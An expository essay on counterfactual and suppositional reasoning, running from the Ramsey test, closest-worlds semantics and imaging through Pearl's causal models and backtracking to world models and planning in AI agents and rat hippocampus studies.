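The Ramsey test, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is a rule for judging sentences of the form "if A, then B". To apply it, a person adds A to her beliefs, changes the rest as little as possible, and checks whether B holds in the result. Berto (2021), in *Equivalence in Imagination*, gives the example of someone who sees around noon that John has moved into the kitchen. She drops her belief that he is in the living room and now thinks it likely that he is cooking. Someone who merely supposes that John is in the kitchen makes the same revision but doesn't adopt the result. She believes, on the condition that he is in the kitchen, that he is cooking.

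If the agent treats the supposition exactly like news, it is conditioning. It deletes the cases in which the needle reads high and scales up the probabilities of the remaining cases until they add up to 1. The probability of a storm becomes 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69.

The agent has to suppose that the needle is low, not that it believes the needle is low. Berto supposes that he is prime minister of the UK and concludes that he will give his friends important jobs in government. When he instead supposes that he believes he is prime minister, he concludes that he needs to go to hospital.

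The result, 0.69, is the conditional probability of a storm given that the needle is low. If an agent stores it as the probability of the sentence "if the needle is low, there is a storm", it isn't storing quite what it worked out. David Lewis proved in 1976 that, outside trivial cases, no sentence is guaranteed to have a probability equal to the conditional probability.

Conditioning also handles only one kind of "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" with "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". Anyone who knows that Kennedy was shot should accept the first sentence, but may well reject the second. Likewise, a sailor may say that if the barometer needle is low, a storm is probably coming, but he would not say that if he pushed the needle down with his finger, a storm would probably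 come.

### The closest worlds

Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) looked for the smallest change in the world rather than in the agent's beliefs. On their account, "if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most similar to the actual world among those where A holds. This explains why an extra condition can reverse a conclusion. If I had struck this match, it would have lit, but if I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have. The closest worlds where both conditions hold are less similar to the actual world, and they lack the oxygen the match needs to light.

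The account now depends on what counts as similar. Lewis at first relied on our ordinary sense of overall similarity, and Kit Fine objected that this can give the wrong answer. If President Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. But a world in which he presses it and a short circuit prevents the holocaust is far more like ours than a world in ruins, so ordinary similarity implies that there would have been no holocaust.

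Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for similarity between worlds. Avoiding large, widespread violations of natural law matters most, followed by matching the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible, and then by avoiding even small violations. Rough similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing. The short circuit would need an additional small miracle and would achieve only rough similarity, so the holocaust world is closer to the actual one.

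If the weather is calm and the agent's barometer needle is high, the weather also stays calm under Lewis's ranking when the agent supposes that the needle is low. A storm takes days to build, so a world with a storm would have to differ from ours for days, while a world where a tiny miracle moves the needle matches ours exactly up to that moment.

But the ranking fails in cases that look just as simple. Suppose you decline to bet on a coin toss, and the coin lands heads. People readily accept that if you had bet on heads, you would have won, so they hold the result of the toss fixed even though it came after you declined. Now suppose that Jones always wears his hat in the rain and otherwise puts it on at random. It is raining and he is wearing it. Few people accept that he would have been wearing it if it had been dry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis admitted that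 he wished he knew why such cases came out differently. Many researchers have since adopted the answer that whether Jones wears his hat depends on the rain, while the result of the toss does not depend on the bet.

Champollion, Ciardelli and Zhang (2016) argue that no measure of similarity between worlds is enough to determine what a supposition changes. In their example, a light is on when two switches are both up or both down, and off otherwise. Both are up now. If switch A were down, the light would be off, and the same is true of switch B. But it seems wrong to say that if the switches were not both up, the light would be off, because they might both be down. On an account based on closest worlds, this sentence has to be true, since only one switch is down in the worlds closest to ours.

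### Imaging

Lewis's 1976 paper also described a method he called imaging, which uses closest worlds to calculate probabilities. Imaging moves all the probability of each possible case in which the supposition is false to the closest case in which it is true. Conditioning instead spreads that probability among all the cases in which the supposition is true, in proportion to their existing probabilities.

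| Case | At the start | After conditioning on a low needle | After imaging on a low needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, low needle | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| Storm, high needle | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Calm, low needle | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Calm, high needle | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging moves the 0.72 probability of calm weather with a high needle to calm weather with a low needle, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.2. This is the right answer when the sailor is holding the needle down with his finger.

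The answer is right only because the table ranks cases with the same weather as closest. If the agent instead gave priority to keeping the barometer accurate, the closest case to calm weather with a high needle would be a storm with a low needle. Imaging would then give a storm a probability of 0.18 + 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.92, which is even higher than the answer from conditioning. So someone has to specify what depends on what before imaging can be used.

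### What imagination holds fixed

Berto considers the question from the imaginer's perspective and calls the activity reality-oriented mental simulation. We can suppose whatever we like, but we mostly don't choose what follows, because that depends on how our beliefs are disposed to adjust. Someone who wonders whether she could jump a stream stays on the subject and changes as little as her supposition allows, so she doesn't imagine that she grows wings.

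Berto turns this into a logic. He writes [A]B for "supposing A, one imagines B". In the first of his two versions, this holds when B is true in all the worlds the person considers on supposing A, and everything B is about is part of what A is about. His example is Stauffenberg's attempt to kill Hitler with a bomb. Supposing that Stauffenberg had put it on the other side of the table, we imagine that Hitler dies. We don't imagine that either Hitler dies or there is life on the planet Kepler-442b, although this follows logically.

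The condition about subject matter is stricter than it looks. It allows the conclusion "Hitler dies" only if a sentence about where a bomb stands is already partly about Hitler's death. Otherwise it excludes the conclusion that made the supposition interesting. The same applies to the barometer, since a sentence about a needle does not mention the weather. Berto takes no position on what topics are, so an agent that used his logic would have to decide how far each topic extends.

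The logic also leaves open which facts to hold fixed. If Caesar had commanded the US troops in the Korean War, he might have used atomic bombs or catapults, depending on whether we hold fixed the weapons available in that war or the ones Caesar knew. It would be wrong to combine the two answers and conclude that he would have used both. Berto replies that the context shifts between the answers, and that we may combine whatever we imagine within a single exercise of imagination. That seems right, but it means an agent has to fix the context before it starts and keep a record of it.

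Chains of imagined events raise a further problem. Someone who supposes that he is wearing a red shirt in Pamplona imagines that bulls are chasing him. If he supposes both that he is wearing the shirt and that bulls are chasing him, he imagines dying in the street. But if he supposes only that he is wearing the shirt, he does not imagine dying. Berto credits this example to Claudio Calosi and treats it as a possible counterexample to a rule that his first version validates once he adds a principle about equivalent suppositions. Under that rule, supposing only the shirt would be enough for him to imagine dying. The rule is wrong because each step in a chain can be more likely than not when the whole chain is not. If each of the two steps is 70 per cent likely given what came before, the chain has a probability of only 0.49.

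### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced similarity with a description of what depends on what. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) describes his framework, which uses structural causal models. Such a model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and an equation for each remaining variable that determines its value from the other variables.

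The barometer needs two background variables, the weather and the state of the instrument. The instrument works with probability 0.9 and shows the opposite of the weather with probability 0.1. Under its equation, the needle reads low when there is a storm and the instrument works, or when it is calm and the instrument is faulty. We can add a harbour master who raises a warning flag whenever the needle is low.

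To suppose that someone forces the needle low, the agent replaces the needle's equation with "needle = low". Pearl calls this an intervention. The flag goes up because the needle appears in its equation. The weather doesn't depend on the needle, so the probability of a storm stays at 0.2. An intervention affects only the variables that depend, directly or indirectly, on the one it sets.

Suppose the agent has seen a storm and a low needle, and asks what would have happened if the needle had read high. Pearl's procedure for answering this has three steps.

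1. Infer the background conditions from what happened. Only a storm and a working instrument produce a storm with a low needle, so both are certain.
2. Change the variable. The agent replaces the needle's equation with "needle = high".
3. Predict again, using the background from the first step and the altered equations. The storm is still certain, but the flag stays down, and a skipper who looks only at the flag sails into the storm.

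The supposed world has to share its background conditions with the actual one. If the agent skips the first step, it gets a storm probability of 0.2, which describes an average day instead of the day it is asking about. The first step also works when the agent knows less. If it has seen only the low needle and not the sky, it infers a storm with probability 0.69, and supposing that the needle had read high leaves this at 0.69. Seeing a high needle instead would have lowered the probability to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03. The storm probability given a high needle can therefore be 0.03, 0.2, 0.69 or 1, depending on what the agent has seen and whether it is imagining an observation or an intervention.

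### Why data about what happened do not settle it

An agent needs the right equations to follow these steps, and it can't determine them from its records alone. Suppose a model assumes that the barometer needle controls the weather. It gives the needle a 0.26 probability of being low, and a storm a probability of 0.69 when the needle is low and 0.03 when it is high. This model reproduces all four cases in the data exactly, but it wrongly predicts that pushing the needle down will raise the probability of a storm to 0.69. For this reason, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a useful world model to predict how the environment changes under intervention, and not only how observations vary together.

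The agent can correct this mistake by pushing the needle down a few times. But experiments don't settle every counterfactual. Suppose there was a storm and the needle read low, and the agent asks what the needle would have shown in calm weather. Consider two makes of barometer whose faults occur independently each day. The first works properly on 90 per cent of days and shows the opposite of the weather on 10 per cent. The second works properly on 80 per cent of days, sticks at low on 10 per cent and sticks at high on 10 per cent. Both read low in 90 per cent of storms and 10 per cent of calm spells, and these rates would be the same even if an experimenter could switch storms on and off.

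With the first make, an instrument that read low in a storm was working, so it would certainly have read high in calm weather. With the second, the probability is 8/9 that it was working and 1/9 that it was stuck at low, in which case it would have read low in calm weather too. Experiments cannot distinguish the two makes, because nobody can observe the same day both with and without a storm.

Bareinboim, Correa, Ibeling and Icard proved a general result of this kind, the causal hierarchy theorem, in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022). They distinguish three levels of questions: what one will see, what will happen if one intervenes, and what would have happened if things had been different. For almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, complete answers at one level leave some questions at the next level open. Other questions at the next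 level can still be answered. For example, with either make of barometer, the storm would still have come if the needle had read high, because the answer depends only on the fact that the needle doesn't affect the weather.

### A correction for learned world models

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) studies this problem in joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). These neural networks learn from images to predict a compact list of features of the next image instead of its pixels.

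The paper's simplest example has two actions and a hidden quantity U, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The first action's outcome is U. The second action's outcome is U in one possible world and 1 − U in another. In both worlds, each action produces outcomes spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an agent could not tell which world it is in from any amount of ordinary data. But if the first action produced 0.9, the second would have produced 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other.

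A generative model turns random noise into outcomes, so one way to simulate a counterfactual is to recover the noise behind an observed outcome and reuse it with a different action. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that one can relabel the noise separately for each action without changing any prediction about ordinary data, and that different labellings can give different counterfactuals. Neither a more powerful model nor better calibration reveals which labelling is right. An agent could have exactly the right confidence in every prediction it can ever check and still be wrong about what would have happened.

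Something has to come from outside the data, and the paper takes it from physics. Its correction is

outcome under the other action = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken.

Suppose a model predicted that a boat would end up at 10 m, but an unobserved current carried it to 12 m. If the model predicts 6 m for a different command, the estimated position under that command is 6 + (12 − 10) = 8 m. This assumes that the current would have added the same 2 m under both commands. The correction keeps the background conditions fixed, as Pearl's procedure requires, and doesn't need an estimate of the current itself.

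This assumes that the current adds its own push. If the boat went too far because its engine delivered 20 per cent more than commanded, the other command would have taken it to 6 × 1.2 = 7.2 m. The single observation of 12 m fits both explanations.

The error of the correction depends on how much the hidden disturbance alters the effect of switching actions. If the disturbance doesn't alter that effect and the model's average predictions are exact, the correction is exact. When the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, each changes the other's effect only by first moving the boat, which takes time. The paper proves that for short steps, the share of the variation due to the disturbance that the correction leaves unexplained is at most proportional to the square of the step's length. No method that uses the same information can improve on this rate in the worst case.

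The proof needs several conditions that can fail in practice. If a skipper feels the current and steers against it, the training data is unsuitable because his commands carry information that the model lacks. The model also has no data on hard turns if it is trained on an autopilot that never makes them. The step must be short and free of collisions, and the features must capture what determines the boat's response and be of the right kind. For an underwater vehicle's pitch, for example, the correction works with the sine but fails with the cosine, which is the same for equal tilts up and down.

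The experiments used simulators, where the researchers could replay an event with the same disturbance and a different action. They measured how much of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes each method explained. In four environments, including a robot hand and a ball-in-cup game, the ordinary world models explained 38 to 46 per cent, and the same models with the correction explained 86 to 96 per cent. A predictor with a perfect model of the simulator but no information about what had happened explained only about 50 per cent. When the researchers gave the correction an outcome from a different event, its score fell to between −15 and 6 per cent, so the gain depended on using the outcome of the same event. Reaching 90 to 94 per cent for the underwater vehicle took sixteen times more data.

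For each event that had just occurred, the researchers also asked which action would have reached a given goal. The corrected model found such an action in 35 to 69 per cent of events, compared with 9 to 25 per cent for the uncorrected model and 14 to 23 per cent for the perfect simulator without the outcome.

When the disturbance multiplied the command, as in the engine example, models with the correction explained at most 11 per cent of the variation, compared with 41 to 42 per cent for the uncorrected models. The correction also failed when a pusher might or might not touch a block.

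The paper measures whether the correction helps by comparing its error with the error of ignoring the outcome. An agent can't calculate this ratio in advance from ordinary records, because it requires pairs of outcomes that those records never contain. The records can still provide a warning sign. If outcomes vary more under strong commands than under weak ones, the disturbance probably multiplies the command. But the correction can do harm even when this sign is absent. In the example with U and 1 − U, outcomes vary equally under both actions, yet the correction's squared error is four times that of ignoring the outcome. The evidence also comes entirely from simulations of single steps, and the paper leaves chaining several counterfactual steps to future work.

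### Reasoning back to causes

Pearl's second step breaks a law, so the needle no longer responds to the weather in the supposed world. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that in a deterministic world, an outcome can differ only if the laws or the background conditions differ. Pearl and Lewis change the laws, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps them and changes the background conditions.

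In the earlier example of a day with a storm and a low needle, if the needle had read high and the laws had held, either the instrument was at fault or there was no storm. To decide between these, the agent needs a measure of how readily each background condition changes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues discuss a proposal by Lucas and Kemp (2015), in which each background variable keeps its actual value with probability s and otherwise takes a new value at random. The probability of a storm is 0.03 when s is 0, which is the same as conditioning on a high needle. It rises to about 0.07 when s is one half and approaches 0.11 as s approaches 1, whereas Pearl's procedure gives a probability of 1.

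The two methods give answers about as different as they could be, and neither is mistaken. Someone should backtrack when asking what she could have inferred about the weather from a high reading, but not when asking whether a faulty needle would have kept the storm away. People appear to switch between the methods in this way. In experiments by Gerstenberg and colleagues (2013), participants were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of a supposed event, and most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects.

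Backtracking usually has many solutions. In one example from von Kügelgen and colleagues, Y is the sum of X and a background quantity, both equal to 1. If Y had been 3 instead of 2, X might have been 2, or the background quantity might have been 2, or both might have been 1.5. A third variable that depends on X and Y would then have been 4, 3 or 3.5, respectively. The agent's measure of closeness alone determines which of these answers is chosen, as similarity did for Lewis.

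Unrestricted backtracking may also revise conditions unrelated to the supposition. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) therefore has the agent specify which background conditions may change before it works out how they change. *Transporting the Past* (2026) deals with cases where the facts leave several backgrounds possible, so the agent must shift a probability distribution rather than a single state.

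Choosing the closest world does not by itself rule out backtracking. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) considers two children who throw rocks at a bottle. The first child's rock shatters it. If neither child throws in the closest state where the second child doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole in that state, and the second child's throw counts as a cause of the breakage even though his rock never hit the bottle. Backtracking is therefore a risky way to assign blame. It also can't teach an agent what it can control, because models with different causal structures can give identical backtracking answers, as von Kügelgen and colleagues prove. For example, an agent that only backtracked could not tell whether moving a barometer's needle would change the weather.

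### Suppositions that could not be true

Suppose a perfect barometer, which always shows the weather, had read high in a storm. Backtracking gives no answer, because no background conditions produce both a storm and a high reading under the laws. An intervention sets the needle to high. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe a proposal by the philosopher Tyrus Fisher that combines the two methods. The agent backtracks if it can, and otherwise makes as few interventions as possible.

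Interventions don't help when the supposition contradicts logic or arithmetic. For example, 91 is 7 times 13, so there is no possible world where it is prime. On Lewis's account, every conditional that starts from such a supposition is true, including both "If 91 were prime, it would be divisible by 7" and "If 91 were prime, it would not be divisible by 7". An agent therefore can't use this account to compare the consequences of an impossible supposition.

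The first version of Berto's logic excludes conclusions about the weather because they are off the topic. But a sentence and its negation have the same topic, so the agent still imagines both that 91 is prime and that it isn't. His second version adds impossible worlds, where the laws of logic can fail, so the agent can imagine that 91 is prime without also imagining everything else about it. However, very little then follows automatically. Even the step from "A and B" to "A" can fail in an impossible world unless an added rule guarantees it. Somebody has to choose these rules, just as somebody had to write McCarthy's lifting axioms. An agent that can prove it will not take a certain action faces a similar difficulty when it supposes that it takes that action.

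## Planning by imagining actions

An agent deciding what to do usually imagines actions it could really take. It should treat each one as an intervention. For example, a skipper who imagines staying in harbour should not take this as evidence of a storm. After comparing his options, he carries one out, which makes what he imagined real.

Most planning systems repeat the same five steps:

1. Propose actions, or sequences of actions.
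2. Run the world model forward from the present state under each proposal. The sequence of imagined states that results is a rollout.
3. Score each rollout by how good its outcomes are.
4. Choose the best proposal and carry out its first action.
5. Observe what really happened, and start again from there.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*, use a standard formula for the third step. The score of a sequence of H actions is

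r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·V.

Each r is the reward the model predicts for one action. V is an estimate of the reward the agent can still earn from the sequence's final state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a delivery robot has half a battery and plans two actions ahead, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Delivering a nearby parcel earns 4 points and uses half a battery. Delivering a distant parcel earns 10 points and uses a full battery. Charging takes a turn and earns nothing. The robot assigns 5 points to ending with a full battery, 4 to ending with half a battery, 2 to ending at the depot with a flat battery, and 0 to being stranded in the street.

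| Sequence | First reward | Second reward | V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby parcel, then distant parcel | 4 | 0 (stranded) | 0 | 4.00 |
| Nearby parcel, then charge | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 + 0.81 × 5 = 8.05 |
| Charge, then nearby parcel | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 = 6.84 |
| Charge, then distant parcel | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 2 = 10.62 |

The best plan starts with the action that earns no immediate reward. A greedy robot compares only the first rewards, so it delivers the nearby parcel and can then score at most 8.05.

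The robot's ranking depends on its model. If the long trip really fails 30 per cent of the time and strands the robot, charging and then delivering the distant parcel is worth only 0.7 × 10.62 = 7.43, and the robot should have taken the nearby parcel first. Any estimate of the long trip's success rate below about 76 per cent would have led it to the right choice.

In *ParallelWorld*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a planner proposes several actions, a simulator or image generator produces the view each would lead to, and a verifier drops the unpromising branches. The agent carries out only the first action of the best branch, because later imagined states are more likely to be wrong. In 26 of 28 categories of questions about simulated scenes, this system was more accurate than an agent that explored without looking ahead. Accuracy rose from 71 to 90 per cent on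 questions about changes the agent had not seen happen, but fell from 60 to 50 per cent on questions about rigid containers.

In these question-answering tasks, however, the views came from the benchmark's own simulator. The agent could move to see what was really behind a box, then have the simulator undo the move. The gain shows that looking ahead helps when the model is exact, but not that the agent could imagine what was behind the box.

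A learned model can also produce realistic futures and still be a poor guide to action, because choosing an action depends on the differences between futures. In a building where every corridor looks the same, turning left and turning right lead to nearly identical views but to different places. Zhou and Zhang use the term "counterfactual collapse" for a model that represents two such futures as nearly the same. They trained a model to represent futures differently when their outcomes differ, and it reached the goal in 79 per cent of runs in a maze of this kind, compared with 67 per cent for the best of five other models. The training used the simulator to determine which outcomes differed, and a robot in a real building would need another way to do this.

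### Planning at the moment of choice and planning in advance

An agent with five possible actions at each step would have to imagine 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, sequences to try every ten-step plan. Planners therefore have to be selective. In model-predictive control, which engineers often use for continuous controls such as a steering angle, the agent imagines a limited number of candidate sequences, carries out the first action of the best one and plans again.

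Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible futures instead. In each round, the program follows a path down the tree, preferring actions that have scored well so far or that it has rarely tried. It adds one new state at the end of the path, estimates that state's value, and uses the estimate to update the average score of every action on the path. After many rounds, it has spent most of its computation on the promising branches. DeepMind's MuZero searches this way with a learned model. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that MuZero achieved superhuman performance in several domains without access to their rules, using a model that predicts only what is needed for planning.

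These methods plan at decision time, but an agent can also use its model beforehand to practise. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. Richard Sutton introduced the classic method for practising with a model in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its estimate of how good the action was and records the result in its model. It then takes a number of imagined steps. For each one, it picks a state it has visited and an action it has tried there, uses the model to predict the result, and updates its estimate as though the step had just happened.

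Suppose a robot finds a charger at the end of a corridor ten steps long. If it learns only from real steps, one at a time, then after its first walk it knows only that the last step was good, because every earlier step led to a place that still seemed worthless. Each further walk lets it learn the value of one earlier step, so it needs ten walks to learn that the first step is good. A Dyna agent can learn the value of all ten steps after a single walk, because it also learns from imagined steps.

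The Dreamer systems apply this idea to agents that learn from images. In the first version, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in *Dream to Control* (2019), the agent collects real experience and trains a network to encode each image as a compact state and to predict the next state and reward for a given action. A second network, the actor, chooses actions in rollouts, which are imagined sequences of these states. A third, the critic, estimates the rewards beyond the end of each rollout. The actor learns to prefer actions that lead to high imagined returns, then acts in the real environment without search. DreamerV3 (2023) learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned a model of Minecraft from recordings, practised only inside that model, and then obtained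 diamonds in the real game.

An agent that has practised in advance on imagined experience can act at once, while one that plans by searching must search at every step. But if someone blocks a corridor, the searching agent only needs to correct its model, and its next plan will avoid the obstruction. The agent that practised will keep walking towards it until it has practised again with the corrected model. Any errors in the imagined experience also become part of its habits, and no rollout remains from which to trace them.

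### Desirability that flows backwards

In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, the agent plans backward from desirable outcomes. If A is desirable and the agent predicts that B will lead to A, then B inherits desirability from A, and so does anything the agent predicts will lead to B. Yudkowsky calls this a causal goal system. Outcomes that are desirable in themselves are supergoals, and the steps towards them are subgoals, which stay desirable only as long as the agent expects them to lead there.

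In his example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it 8.94. The agent chooses A, which has an advantage of 14.81. If a new event E has an 83 per cent chance of leading to A, E's desirability is 0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29. If one of A's consequences then becomes less attractive and A's desirability drops to 19, A's advantage falls to 10.06 and E's desirability to 8.35.

Yudkowsky adds the condition "all else being equal", which matters because the value of E depends on how likely A is without it. If A would happen half the time without E, then E raises its probability by only 33 percentage points and is worth 0.33 × 14.81 = 4.89. He also writes that predictions are usually, but not always, transitive. Where they are not, as with the red shirt in Pamplona, desirability should not flow back along the whole chain.

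On this account, subgoals are stored intermediate results. An agent with enough computing power could skip them and score each action directly by how well it served the supergoals. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could not search to the end of most games, so it counted pieces and assessed positions, although only winning mattered. V in the formula above is also a stored result. Such results go out of date. If the customer cancels the distant parcel, the delivery robot has less reason to charge first, but it will keep doing so unless it updates its estimate of what charging is worth.

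The agent relies on the same predictions whichever direction it calculates in. In Yudkowsky's example, a mind that wants a wet sponge and believes that fire makes sponges wet will set the sponge on fire.

### Whether planning requires a world model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise from reacting to it without any internal representation. Many systems have since learned complicated tasks without an explicit model. The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use the term for predictive dynamics models, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

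In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model narrowly as any approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They prove that an agent must have learned such a model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state and can reach any state from any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent is a fixed rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. A goal may be a chain of up to n subgoals or a choice between several chains. For example, a maintenance robot may either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that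 of the best possible agent.

Given such an agent, one can work out every transition probability P from its choices alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives the agent goals that it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. Suppose that pressing a lever sometimes opens a door. We could ask the agent to commit to either at most 30 openings in 100 presses or more than 30. A competent agent chooses whichever is more likely, so we can vary the threshold of 30 and find where its choice switches. The switching point shows how often the agent acts as if the lever works, which must be close to how often it really works because the agent is competent.

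For a transition that happens half the time, a perfect agent that can handle chains of 51 subgoals yields an estimate of the transition's probability within 0.10 of the truth. For an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the error limit is 0.14 with chains of 51 subgoals and 0.07 with chains of 201. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it succeeds half as often as the best possible agent on long tasks.

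The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. With P = 0.01 and a perfect agent at 51 subgoals, the error can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability itself. The model could assign the event a probability of zero or three times the true value. Under the theorem, an agent could be good at everything we tested and still be badly wrong about the chance of the robot falling downstairs.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no model if its goals concern only what happens immediately after its first action. Even when such an agent acts perfectly, its choices can't be used to infer useful bounds on the transition probabilities.

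The experiments used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and as the agents learned to handle longer chains, its error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the chain length.

The theorem does not show that the agent plans. A huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the conditions, and one could recover the transition probabilities from it, even though looking up an action involves no imagining. Richens and colleagues accept that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning. The model also need not include all the causal knowledge needed to evaluate suppositions. If two features of the world change at the same moment, an agent can achieve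 its goals perfectly without knowing which affects the other.

The assumption that the agent sees everything is also unrealistic, and Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about features it cannot see. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to such cases.

### Finding imagined futures in a brain and a network

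Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it plans by imagining. In *Constant Sub-second Cycling between Representations of Possible Futures in the Hippocampus* (2020), Kay and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, while rats ran through a maze with a fork. Some hippocampal cells fire when the rat is in a particular place. As a rat approached the fork, cells for the left path and cells for the right path fired in alternation, one path in each cycle of roughly 125 milliseconds.

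Vollan and colleagues, in *Left–Right-Alternating Theta Sweeps in Entorhinal–Hippocampal Maps of Space* (2025), found that the position represented in a rat's brain sweeps outwards from the animal, to the left in one theta cycle and to the right in the next. The sweeps reached places the rat had never visited and could not enter, and they kept alternating during dreaming sleep. The researchers suggest that this pattern covers the surrounding space efficiently. The alternation alone doesn't show that the rat is choosing between two options, though a brain could use such sweeps to compare two paths at a fork.

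Researchers can run a stronger test on an artificial network, because they can alter an imagined future and see whether the behaviour changes. Bush and colleagues did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no built-in world model and had learned from 250 million moves on 8×8 boards.

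Probes trained on the network's activations predicted, for every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They did this far better than probes that read only the board. Together, the predictions formed a map of the moves the network was going to make.

As the network computed, routes on the maps grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles, the network dropped an obvious route that would not work and found a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five turns before moving, the routes they decoded matched its later moves more closely.

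Finally, they built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' patterns to the activations to make the network represent the long route as its plan. Depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, the player took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent when they added random patterns of similar strength. The same test on box routes succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random patterns. Results varied widely between random patterns, but the probes' patterns worked better in every layer.

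This is good evidence that the network acts on its plans, but weaker evidence for rollouts in the strict sense. Bush and colleagues decoded paths rather than a sequence of complete boards, and the search ran in both directions. They still count this as planning, because their definition requires only that the agent predict the consequences of its plans by some method. They found signs of the same behaviour in a second game and in a different kind of network, but leave open how general it is.

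### Agents that misuse a simulator and agents trained to imagine

An agent with a good world model does not necessarily benefit from it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, all of which accept text and images. The agents had to cross a frozen lake, navigate rooms, control a robot arm and solve Sokoban puzzles. On each turn, an agent could either act or try out an action in a simulator that exactly copied the environment. For comparison, the same agents also did the tasks without being told about the simulator.

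With the simulator, the average success rate fell by 4 to 8 percentage points for six of the nine models, stayed level for one, and rose by 1 point for GPT-5 and 2 points for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 gained 12 points on the frozen lake and 8 in Sokoban but lost 3 in navigation. It used the simulator in only 21 per cent of the tasks. Low use can't fully explain the poor results, because Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in more than 99 per cent of the tasks and had the largest drop, from 35 to 27 per cent. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, performance fell further.

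The agents also answered questions about pictures and could use a video generator as the simulator. Access to it changed average accuracy by at most one point, and several models almost never used it.

When agents failed, they tended to simulate the same things repeatedly without making progress, or to misread the results. Many used the simulator only to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several. Agents that simulated more often also succeeded less often, but this may be because they simulated more when a task was hard. Some of the loss may also come from the procedure that Qian and colleagues describe, in which a simulated step counts towards the turn limit just as a real one does. An agent could therefore fail by running out of turns, especially when it had to simulate every action.

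*Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) reports much better results with an agent called Agima. A single network with 14 billion parameters proposes an action, generates a picture of the result, and treats the picture as its next observation. The researchers first trained it on worked examples that followed one plan from start to finish, tried and rejected an alternative action at certain steps, or compared two complete plans. The control was a copy of the network trained to produce actions without pictures.

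The researchers trained both versions on easy puzzles and tested them on harder ones, varying how many moves the agent had to make before it saw the real environment again. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved, with the control in brackets.

| Moves between real observations | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53 (10) | 38 (25) | 59 (54) |
| 5 | 40 (2) | 37 (1) | 40 (23) |
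| 10 | 15 (0) | 7 (0) | 21 (2) |
| No real observation after the first | 19 (0) | 6 (0) | 3 (0) |

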